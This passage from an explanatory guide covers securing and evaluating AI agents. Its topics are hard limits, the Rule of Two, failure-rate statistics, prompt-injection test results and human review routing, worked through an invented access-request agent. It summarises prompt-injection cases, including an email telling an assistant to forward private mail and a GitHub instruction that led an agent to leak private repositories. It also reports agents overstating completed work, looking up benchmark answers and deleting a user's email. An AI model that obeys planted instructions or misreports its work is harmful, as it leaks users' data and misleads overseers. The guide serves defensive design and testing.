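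**Allowed network destinations.** A firewall or similar program can let an agent connect only to addresses on a list. This limit matters even when each tool call matches what the user wanted, because one call can pass on sensitive information from another. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes this kind of leak and recommends marking sensitive data when the agent reads it, then blocking any call that would send marked data to an unauthorised destination.

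A list of allowed destinations is simpler than tracking data in this way, but someone has to maintain it, and legitimate work will sometimes need an address that is missing. Data can also leak through an allowed destination. If the list includes an email service, for instance, the agent can email data to anyone unless the company also restricts recipients. The software enforcing the list can also have flaws, as the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident showed.

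**Spending and rate caps.** A cap stops an agent after it has spent a set amount or taken a set number of actions. The invented company's agent handles about 400 requests per working day, so a cap somewhat above that would stop the agent if a fault made it grant roles continuously. It would also interrupt legitimate work on a day when many new employees started. A cap does not prevent a single very harmful action, such as granting an attacker the one role they need.

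**Delayed deletion.** When an agent asks to delete data, the system can hide it and remove it permanently only after a waiting period. For logs and audit records, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a stricter version, in which a person must review and approve each deletion request before it is carried out. Keeping the data longer takes up storage and can conflict with a legal duty to erase personal data promptly. The waiting period helps only if somebody notices a mistaken deletion before it ends.

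**Backups out of the agent's reach.** A backup protects against an agent only if none of the agent's credentials can delete or overwrite it. In practice, this means keeping it in a separate account, preferably with another provider. The company pays for the extra storage and has to practise restoring data to know that the copies work. If it does have to restore, it loses any work done since the last copy. Neither backups nor delayed deletion can reverse a disclosure of data.

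OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For example, a payment system can itself reject any transfer above a threshold, and a code repository can block any change that a person has not approved. These limits hold even if the agent reaches the system by an unexpected route.

Such a rule often has to check the details of a request as well as its type. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes permission to use a tool from permission to use it with a particular recipient, amount or object. For the invented company's agent, a rule on the "grant access" command must also check the role, because the harm depends on it. The agent also needs its own account. If it used an administrator's login, the access system could not apply different rules to the agent and the administrator.

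Many older systems offer only broad permissions, such as full access or none. Someone must also be able to write the rule precisely in advance. A system can easily enforce "no administrator roles" but not "no inappropriate access". The system should check every request against the rule, because ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit a permission checked only when the agent starts.

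### What advisory checks can add

Prompt instructions and checking models (second AI models that evaluate the first one's output or proposed action) are advisory checks. They can catch errors that no simple rule describes, such as a request that is technically allowed but makes no sense for the person's job. OpenAI says they should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

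The evidence for this is strongest where there is an attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study by 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks (summarised in Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*). Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and tried repeatedly, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Human attackers in a competition with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund defeated every defence they faced.

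The attackers were determined and had many attempts, so the figures do not measure how often a defence would fail in ordinary use. But they do show that a low failure rate against a fixed set of test attacks is poor evidence of safety. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests asking separately what malicious text can reach the agent and what the agent can access afterwards. Advisory checks help with the first question, but the second needs hard limits.

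Hard limits have a different weakness, because they cannot stop an action that is permitted but wrong. The invented company's access system can reject administrator roles every time, but it cannot determine whether a salesperson has a good reason to see a marketing folder. A company that relied only on hard limits would have to make them so strict that the agent was barely useful.

### Why permissions must be judged together

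A permission that is fairly safe alone can be dangerous when combined with others. Willison described the best-known example in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). If an agent can read private data, is exposed to text from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world, an attacker can plant text that makes it send that data out. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case on GitHub, where an instruction in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them.

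Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

A session here means work done with a single, continuous context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously. A person should approve its actions, or the organisation should validate them in another reliable way.

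Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. An attacker sends a spam message containing instructions for the assistant to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The developer can block this attack in any of three ways: by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, by giving it no access to private data, or by letting it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each option removes something useful, so the developer has to decide which loss matters least.

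Willison called the rule the best practical advice available while no reliable defence against prompt injection exists, but he objected that Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. A Meta researcher replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it could change only things that do not matter much, for instance in an isolated test environment. Meta nevertheless changed the label to "lower risk".

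The rule also barely covers agents that fail without an attacker. An agent that reads only trusted text but can access and change live systems satisfies the rule, yet it could still delete a database by mistake. Meta acknowledges this and presents the rule as a supplement to giving agents as few permissions as possible. It also admits that some popular uses do not fit the rule well, such as background processes where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

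Deciding which inputs to trust is also difficult. A customer database looks like an internal source, but its contents may come from a form that anyone on the internet can fill in.

Permissions also have to be judged over time. If an agent reads salary records and then loses access to them, the salaries are still in its context. Giving it a web connection at that point would let it leak them, even though it never held both permissions at once. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that a property should stay attached to a session until the organisation discards the whole context.

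They also propose a penalty on access that rises as a session gets closer to a forbidden combination. The penalty is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the forbidden properties that the session has acquired. Under the Rule of Two, the multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two, and the system refuses the third outright. The agent would see these penalties and could choose a route that needs less access. Nobody has yet tested whether agents would use this information sensibly.

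The version proposed by Parkinson and colleagues is stricter than Meta's. Meta would allow an agent to browse the web and then access internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate. This is reasonable because information cannot leave through a connection that closed before the agent read the information. Under the stricter version, the earlier web connection would still count, so the system would refuse internal access.

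Banning risky combinations of permissions can block a lot of legitimate work. In Noyan's study, the bans added no measurable benefit when the permission-predicting model was working. When an attacker bypassed that model, the bans removed 11.5–13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. The study used 15 fairly broad permissions, and bans on combinations of narrower ones might have blocked less legitimate work.

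### The access agent with its limits in place

The invented company's agent has all three properties in the Rule of Two. It reads free text in the "reason for request" field, can see personnel records, and changes people's access. Staff fill in that field, but an attacker with a stolen staff account could too.

The company's most important hard limit is that the agent's credential cannot grant administrator roles. When the agent requests a new grant, the access system checks the requesting account and the role. If the role is on the administrator list, the system refuses and sends the request to a person. It does this whether the agent misread the request, acted on a false claim about the head of IT or gave a different answer from last time. The worst the agent can now do by itself is grant the wrong standard role.

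This only works if the list is complete. In many access systems, one role can include another, so a role with a harmless name might carry administrator powers. The company should also check that the agent cannot edit roles, add people to administrator groups or reset an administrator's password, since any of these could give it the same powers. The company should then try each action with the agent's credential and confirm that the system refuses.

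Other kinds of harm remain possible:

- The agent can still grant wrong standard roles.
- Someone could collect several standard roles that together give access to far more than any one job needs.
- The agent could reveal personnel details in a message to a requester.
- It could refuse valid requests and leave people unable to work.
- A person could approve an administrator request because the agent's summary made it look reasonable.

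The company could also block most wrong grants of standard roles by having the access system reject any role not on the list for the person's job. But this would also reject requests from people covering for a colleague or holding two posts, and an agent that can read an explanation is most useful in these cases. A reasonable compromise would be to enforce the list for the most sensitive standard roles, such as those in finance, and accept some errors in the rest.

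Even with the limit on administrator roles, the agent breaks the Rule of Two because it still reads untrusted text, sees personal data and changes access. To comply, the company could replace the free-text field with a menu, have a person approve each grant, or validate grants with fixed rules. If the company does none of these, it accepts that an attacker may sometimes obtain a standard role.

### The dispute over how far to go

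ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, mainly because agents are hard to test. They also argue that greater autonomy magnifies the effect of design flaws and wrong settings, and that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. For repetitive work, they suggest considering simpler solutions, including dropping low-value processes. The invented company, for example, might be able to use a fixed rule instead of an agent to give every new salesperson the same five roles.

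OpenAI would let organisations expand an agent's access gradually. While confidence is low, a narrow purpose helps a team limit what the agent can reach. As evidence builds that the limits work, the team can consider adding capabilities. Before each expansion, it should document how the agent might fail or be misused, confirm that someone has approved the extra authority, and check that monitoring and recovery are adequate for it. OpenAI's guide allows for agents that send funds or change records, provided there is an independent check before they act.

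OpenAI's main argument against stricter limits is that controls which make legitimate work difficult may discourage people from using approved agents or push them towards less governed ones. This is plausible, and a ban that drives staff to unlisted tools could leave a company worse off. But OpenAI sells agents, so the argument also suits its commercial interests, and the guide includes no data on how often this happens. The agencies have the opposite bias, since they are more likely to face criticism for a serious breach than for work that agents could have done faster.

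The two positions overlap. The agencies also recommend phased deployment, with access and autonomy increasing as evaluation supports it. They describe how to handle agents' high-impact actions, with human approval and credentials issued only at the moment of use, which would be unnecessary if agents never did sensitive work. The two sides disagree about whether controls and good evidence can justify giving an agent a sensitive task today. OpenAI says they can, while the agencies would wait for better standards and evaluation methods.

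The agencies have the better argument when effects can't be undone. A trial without a severe failure may have been too short to include one, and the first failure could do serious harm. Gradual expansion seems reasonable for reversible effects because the company can learn from mistakes it can correct. Both approaches would stop the invented company's agent from granting administrator rights by itself. They would probably differ on standard roles, which the agencies might still consider too sensitive for an agent. For those roles, the company's decision depends on how often the agent is wrong and how quickly someone notices.

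## Measuring how often a tool fails

The invented company can estimate how often its agent is wrong by running it on past requests and comparing its decisions with the correct ones. The result applies only to the version of the agent and the kind of work tested, and it depends heavily on how the company sets up the test.

### Setting up the test

The company should write its criteria for success before it sees any results. Otherwise, staff may excuse a doubtful decision because the agent's explanation sounds reasonable. For each request, the company should specify which roles the person should end up with and whether asking for unnecessary information counts as a failure. It should separately define severe failures, which include any attempt during testing to make the wrong person an administrator, even though the access system would now refuse it.

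Testers should check what the agent changed in the access system and not rely on the agent's own report. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a model that submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them.

The test cases should come from the company's own work. A random draw from the past year's requests is better than a set that staff consider typical or difficult, because people are poor judges of what is hard for a model. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* analyzed 22 models on a set of science questions and found that the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The company can add cases of rare kinds, such as people who hold two posts, but it should report those results separately so that they don't distort the average.

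The agent should also see only what was known when each request arrived. If someone's record already lists the role they requested, the agent can copy the answer.

Someone then has to label each request with the right decision, without relying on the help desk's original decision, which may be wrong. Two people who know the access rules could label each request independently and discuss any differences, which often come from a vague rule. Labelling errors can badly distort the results. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, the agents' measured accuracy rose significantly. The agents also looked less overconfident, because they were no longer marked wrong for correct answers they had been confident in.

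Before running the test, the company should fix and record the model version, prompt, connected tools, permissions and settings. If the provider does not offer a fixed version, the company should record that too. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the model's temperature to get steadier results unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature.

The company should run each request several times and keep every result. A run that crashes or times out counts as a failure. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), which covers about 154,000 agent runs, counts such runs the same way because leaving them out would inflate the scores. If the company also uses the results to choose which requests people review, it will need a separate set of requests to confirm that choice.

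### Why a vendor's score cannot replace the test

Vendors usually publish scores on public benchmarks. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the first measure but not the second. An access request is probably not similar to anything in the benchmark, so neither measure would give the tool's failure rate at the company.

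How often a tool fails also depends on the software around the model. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on 500 coding tasks using two agent programs. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with one program and 34.9% with the other. Vendors test with their own choice of program, tools and prompt, which customers rarely copy exactly.

Small differences between published scores may be due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each set-up ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst scores from the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a new model that scores two or three points higher in a single run may be no better. Runs of the same set-up often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the agent then followed a different strategy.

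Another weakness of public benchmarks is that agents can sometimes look up the answers. NIST found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a hacking challenge by finding a solution online, and one case involving an older OpenAI model. These cases were few, but a customer who saw only the final score could not have detected them. Vendor scores are still useful for choosing which tools to test.

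### What 400 requests can show

Suppose the company tests its agent on 400 past requests and, counting one run of each, finds 24 errors. The measured failure rate is 6%, which would mean 120 errors a week. A different 400 requests would have given a somewhat different figure, so the company should report a range.

The usual range is a 95% confidence interval. If the company drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. Miller's formula starts from the standard error, which measures how much the result tends to vary between samples:

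√(0.06 × 0.94 / 400) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 3.7% to 8.3%. This method is less accurate when the rate is close to zero, and can produce a negative lower limit. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate for which a result of 6% would be within 1.96 standard errors of that rate. It gives about 4.1% to 8.8%, or roughly 80 to 175 errors a week.

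The company should therefore check whether it could cope with 175 errors a week, not just 120. Testing more requests would narrow the interval, but halving its width takes about four times as many requests, and people have to label all of them.

The interval accounts only for chance differences in which cases were sampled. It does not cover wrong labels, a new model version or a change in what staff ask the tool to do, so the company also needs to measure the failure rate after launch.

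### What no severe failures can show

The agent had no severe failures on the 400 requests, but its true rate of severe failure could plausibly be as high as about 0.75%. This is the approximate 95% upper confidence bound from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of requests.

Let p be the true rate of severe failures. The chance that a single request goes by without one is 1 − p, so the chance that all 400 do is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰, assuming the requests are independent. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

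(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 400 × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/400, or 0.75%. In general, after n cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

At 2,000 requests a week, the upper limit of 0.75% is 15 severe failures a week. The real number may well be zero, but the test cannot distinguish zero from 15. To rule out more than one a week, the company would need about 6,000 requests without a severe failure. Ruling out more than one a year would take about 312,000, or three years of requests.

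Testing on this scale therefore cannot replace the hard limit that stops the agent from granting administrator roles.

The evidence may be even weaker than it appears from the 400 requests, because few of them may have involved administrator rights. If only 30 did, finding no failures among them would still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10% on such requests.

### Whether the same requests fail each time

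Two agents that both fail on 6% of runs can differ in how consistently they handle each request. If one has an independent 94% chance of being right on each run of every request, it would get all three runs right on 0.94³, or about 83%, of requests. If the other always fails on the same 6% of requests and always succeeds on the rest, it would get all three runs right on 94% of requests. In the company's test of 400 requests, the first agent would do so on about 332 requests and the second on 376.

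The two patterns call for different responses:

- **Independent failures.** Retries help. If the company runs each request three times before acting and takes the majority decision, the failure rate falls to about 1%, or around 20 errors a week. Nobody can predict which requests will fail, but disagreement between the runs is a useful warning. It would flag about 17% of requests, or 340 a week, most of which the agent would have got right on a single run.
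- **Repeated failures.** Retries cost three times as much and fix nothing, because the agent gives the same wrong answer each time. Agreement between runs is then false reassurance. But if the failures have something in common, such as people with two posts, the company can correct the instructions or send all such requests to a person.

Real agents tend to fall between these extremes. Bjarnason and colleagues tested an agent that solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and 15.5% in all five. If every task had had the same independent chance of success on each run, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. If the same tasks had failed on every run, both would have been 34.4%. So the agent reliably solved some tasks, reliably failed others, and was unpredictable on the rest.

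The company has to run the tool repeatedly to find out which pattern the tool has. NIST's draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026, covers this kind of testing. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in these different ways.

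### Why repeated runs are not extra cases

Running 400 requests three times produces 1,200 results, but they are not independent. If the same 24 requests fail each time, treating the results as independent would narrow the interval to about 4.8% to 7.5% without adding evidence about other requests. The upper limit on severe failures would also appear to fall from 15 a week to five.

Miller recommends averaging the runs of each request into one score, then calculating the interval from those 400 scores. Extra runs still reduce the random part of the error, but each one helps less than the last. In Miller's worked example, running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, six runs cut it by five-ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. After a few runs, the company would usually learn more from labelling new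 requests.

Related requests cause the same problem. If 30 new salespeople start on one day and ask for the same roles, a single misunderstood rule could make the agent fail on all 30. Miller found a large effect of this kind in DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if every question were independent, so the 9,622 questions provide only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones.

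The company should therefore record which requests are related and calculate a clustered standard error, which accounts for related requests tending to succeed or fail together. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for analysing model tests, can calculate this.

**Comparing two versions.** When the company considers a model upgrade, it should run the old and new versions on the same requests and compare their results on each one. This removes much of the noise caused by some requests being harder than others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* shows why the comparison also needs repeated runs. In one trial, a set-up led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because of one task. After three runs of each, the lead had shrunk to 0.0035, with an interval that included zero, and the difference on that task had disappeared.

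Even a fairly large difference between two tools' completion rates can be inconclusive. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) tested two agents, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on the same 100 tasks. OpenClaw completed 31% and NanoBot 25%, but the interval for the difference ran from −3 to 15 percentage points.

### Measuring more than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability, in four groups. They designed the measures to separate reliability from accuracy, since an agent can be wrong often but predictably. The company could easily adapt most of the measures.

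| Group | What the researchers measure | How the company could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same | Run each request five times |
| Robustness | Accuracy with simulated faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions, as a share of normal accuracy | Reword requests, reorder fields in staff records and make some lookups fail |
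| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates right answers from wrong ones, and a score combining the two | Ask for the agent's confidence after each decision and compare it with the labels |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Count violations by severity, including attempts that a hard limit blocked |

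The researchers score consistency of outcome on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A task that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36. An agent that is wrong every time gets a perfect consistency score, so the company should always read this measure alongside the failure rate.

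An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. An agent that reports 94% confidence on every request is perfectly calibrated if it is right 94% of the time, but its confidence is useless for picking out the wrong decisions. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the fraction of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

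The researchers calculate safety by multiplying the chance of breaking a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from 1. They weight low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. One high-severity violation therefore counts the same as four low-severity ones, which would be far too lenient for a wrong grant of administrator rights.

On safety, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. However, another language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, although their reliability had improved less than their accuracy. The agents' use of computing resources varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA, so a spending cap based on one typical run might interrupt legitimate work.

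### How task length affects reliability

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being right, and any mistake ruined the task, an agent would complete 90% of ten-step tasks but only 61% of 50-step tasks. Real agents can correct some mistakes, but an early mistake can also make later ones more likely, for example if the agent wrongly treats someone's job as already checked.

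METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, bases a well-known measure on this relationship. According to Salman and colleagues, researchers time skilled people on software, machine-learning and cyber security tasks, then estimate the length of task at which an agent reaches a given chance of success. METR warns that this length is not the time an agent can work unsupervised, and that organisations cannot assume they can delegate every shorter task. It also found that agents did worse on less structured tasks.

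A task's difficulty is different from its length, and harder tasks do not make every aspect of reliability worse. Across GAIA's three difficulty levels, Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency fell steadily for some models but rose for others. An agent can become more consistent on hard tasks by failing them every time. Calibration and discrimination were modestly worse on harder tasks, while robustness showed no clear pattern.

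Most of the company's requests probably take only a few steps, but it should also include some cases with long histories and report failure rates for short and long cases separately. The OpenClaw agent that deleted its owner's email had worked for weeks before a larger inbox caused it to lose an instruction.

### Success rates under attack

The 6% failure rate does not cover prompt injection, which needs a separate test. An attack success rate depends on how skilled the attackers are, how well they know the tool and how many attempts they get, so it is only meaningful when reported with those conditions.

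NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, shows how much attackers' effort matters. It describes tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then designed attacks specifically for the same model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the testers had not used to develop it.

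NIST also found that repeated attempts raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The model tested is long out of date, but more recent figures also depend heavily on the number of attempts.

A model can be very vulnerable to attack in one setting and appear secure in another. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 report on the model's testing, gives results for several settings. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

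Newer models have improved at resisting prompt injection. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results for Opus 5, whose system card Anthropic published in July. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where Opus 5 operated a web browser.

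These are large improvements, but Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and the browser result applies to its own software. The 129 scenarios in the browser test were also not a random sample of future attacks, because real attackers look for whatever the test left out, so the rule of three cannot be used to put an upper limit of about 2.3% on the failure rate.

A company cannot reliably calculate the chance that an attack succeeds over many attempts from the chance that it succeeds on one. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 4.7% success rate on one attempt against Opus 4.5, an older model. The formula gives 99% within 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%, probably because attacks succeeded quickly in some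 scenarios and failed every time in others. The measured rate is not a safe upper limit either, because a skilled attacker who learns from each failure could do better than a fixed set of attacks.

Independent evidence suggests that no leading model is immune to hijacking. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models, and succeeded at least once against every model. More capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. A company's own tests can therefore include attacks that have already beaten a highly resistant model.

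To test its agent, the invented company could ask skilled testers to put malicious instructions in the "reason for request" field and adapt them over several rounds. It should report how often the testers succeed within a stated number of attempts, with separate figures for wrong standard roles, leaked personnel details and attempts to grant administrator rights. The company can also limit how many attempts a real attacker gets, for example by sending an account's requests to a person after several refusals.

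## Deciding which work a person reviews

If staff spent four minutes on each of the 2,000 weekly requests, the invented company would need about 133 hours of review a week, and its agent would save little work. The company therefore has to choose which requests a person sees. It can always require a person's approval for certain high-consequence actions, which protects against rare failures that would do great harm. It can also have a person take over the requests the agent is most likely to get wrong, which mainly reduces the number of ordinary errors.

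### Approval by consequence

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend human approval for actions where a mistake would do serious harm. Their examples are system resets, network egress (traffic leaving the organisation's network) and the deletion of critical records. They advise classifying an agent's possible actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility to find the ones that need approval. Likelihood should probably count least, because an organisation can rarely prove that a severe failure is unlikely. For instance, the company's 400 clean test cases could not rule out 15 severe failures a week.

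The obvious candidate for human review at the company is a grant of administrator rights. When the agent requests one, the access system already refuses it and sends the request to a person, so this approval is a hard limit. The company might also require review for grants of the most sensitive finance roles and for any change that affects many people at once.

The agent's confidence should not affect which work a person reviews. If an attacker writes in a request that the head of IT has already approved it, the agent may be both wrong and very confident.

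The list also has to be short enough that people take each approval seriously. Read literally, "network egress" would include every web page an agent looks up, and staff who had to approve hundreds of harmless lookups would probably start approving them out of habit. Requiring approval only for destinations that are not on an allowlist would be more workable.

The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a person also approve those with high stakes. Using agents as reviewers saves staff time, but agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, so their agreement is only an advisory check.

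### Routing by doubt

For the remaining requests, the company needs a routing signal, an observable score that tends to be lower when the agent is wrong. Two common choices are the agent's stated confidence and the agreement between repeated runs. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 eight times whether each chatbot response was safe and used the share of "safe" votes as the score. On one set of 7,040 responses, the average score was 0.83 for those people considered safe and 0.05 for those they considered unsafe.

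The company then sets a threshold. If a request's score reaches the threshold, the agent's decision stands, and if not, the request goes to a person. The effect on overall reliability follows from a formula that Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use in *READY or Not*, a September 2026 paper from Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. It needs three quantities:

- *c* is the share of requests where the agent's decision stands without review.
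- *a* is the agent's success rate on those requests.
- *h* is the review success rate, the share of cases sent to a person that end up right.

Out of every 100 requests, 100 × *c* stand without review, and a fraction *a* of those are right. The other 100 × (1 − *c*) go to a person, and a fraction *h* of those end up right. Adding the two groups and dividing by 100 gives:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

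Suppose the company sets its threshold so that the agent's decisions are final for 70% of requests, and 98% of those decisions are right. The other 30%, which include all administrator requests, go to staff, who get 95% of them right. This example and its figures are invented.

0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.686 + 0.285 = 0.971

Reliability rises from 94% without review to 97.1%. Staff review 600 requests a week, which takes 40 hours at four minutes each.

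| Arrangement | Reliability | Wrong decisions a week |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 94.0% | 120 |
| 600 doubtful requests reviewed, staff 95% right | 97.1% | 58 |
| 600 doubtful requests reviewed, staff 85% right | 94.1% | 118 |
| 600 doubtful requests reviewed, staff always right | 98.6% | 28 |
| 600 requests chosen at random, staff 95% right | 94.3% | 114 |

If staff get only 85% right, the company spends the same 40 hours and gains almost nothing, because the agent was already right on most of the requests it passed on. The agent's overall success rate is 94%, and the decisions that stand contribute 68.6 points of that. The other 25.4 points must come from the 30% of requests that go to staff, so the agent is right on 25.4/30, or about 84.7%, of those, which is also what a reviewer would score by approving every decision without reading it.

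The gain from review is therefore (1 − c) × (h − b), where *b* is the agent's success rate on the requests it passes on. Review helps only to the extent that people do better than the agent on those requests.

If the company wants 97% reliability, it can solve the formula for *h*:

h = (0.97 − 0.686) / 0.30 ≈ 0.947

Staff must get at least about 94.7% of the reviewed requests right, so even the assumed 95% leaves little room for error.

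Staff can reach a 95% success rate while missing about a third of the agent's errors. The 600 requests contain about 92 of these errors. If staff corrected 62 of them and changed nothing else, 30 decisions, or 5%, would still be wrong. If they also changed ten correct decisions to wrong ones, they would have to correct 72 errors to get the same result.

The company can record when reviewers correct a machine error, accept one, change a correct output unnecessarily, or pass an ambiguous case to someone else. Lonkar (2026) lists these outcomes in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper on software that reads financial documents. Whether staff can reach 95% depends partly on how much time they have and what information they see.

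Almost all of the improvement comes from using the routing signal to send people the right requests. If the company picked 600 requests at random instead, the agent would be right on 94% of the others, and reliability would be only 94.3%.

### Choosing a threshold and confirming it

Picking a round number such as 90% is a poor way to set a confidence threshold for human review. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies photographs of surface defects in manufactured goods and sends any result below 90% confidence to a person. In a test on 270 images, it sent 237 to people, who would have found only two errors. Both were among the 14 images with confidence below 60%, so a threshold of 60% would have caught the same errors with 14 reviews. Two errors are too few to justify that threshold for future images, but they suggest that 90% was far too cautious for this classifier.

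*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar drawback for decisions made by agents. With a threshold of 0.5, the system made 69% of decisions without escalating them, and 250 of those 251 were valid. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced that share to 44%, although there were almost no errors left to prevent.

The company should therefore choose its threshold from labelled cases of its own. Chatrath and colleagues propose a procedure for this:

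1. Run the agent on the cases, and record its routing signal and whether each decision was right.
2. Split the cases at random into a development set and a qualification set.
3. On the development set, find the threshold that meets the reliability target with the least review. The researchers add a safety margin to the target at this stage.
4. Freeze the threshold and apply it to the qualification set.
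5. Calculate a lower confidence bound on reliability, and accept the threshold only if this bound reaches the target.

The second set is necessary because the threshold that performs best on one set of cases usually does so partly by luck. If the threshold fails in step 5 and the company adjusts it, the company needs new cases for the next test, because the old ones have become part of the development set.

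The agent finishes its work before the company decides whether a person should review it, so the company can test many thresholds on saved results. If people intervened partway through, for example by answering the agent's questions, each intervention would change what the agent did next, and the company would have to run or simulate the agent again to test each rule.

Requiring the lower bound to meet the target is stricter than requiring the estimate to meet it. Suppose the company chooses its threshold using the 400 requests it has already labelled, then labels another 400. The agent's decision stands in 280 of these, and 274 of those decisions are right. If staff get 95% of the other 120 right, the estimated reliability is 97.0%, which just meets the 97% target. However, the 95% lower bound on the agent's success rate for the 280 requests is about 95.8%, which puts the lower bound on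 overall reliability at about 95.6%. The company therefore has good evidence that it meets a 95% target, but not a 97% one.

More labelling would not easily fix this. If the true figures were those in the example, reliability would be 97.1%, only 0.1 percentage points above the target, and the company would need roughly 37,000 labelled requests to confirm the difference. It would do better to choose a threshold with a larger margin, improve its reviewers' accuracy or accept a lower target.

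Labelling more cases can reduce the amount of review. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines AI models that judge other models' answers and pass doubtful ones to a stronger model. With a rule based on a lower confidence bound, the typical share passed on fell from 32% with 96 labelled cases to 13% with 384. The larger sample reduced the uncertainty, so the rule could safely accept more judgements.

### The READY study

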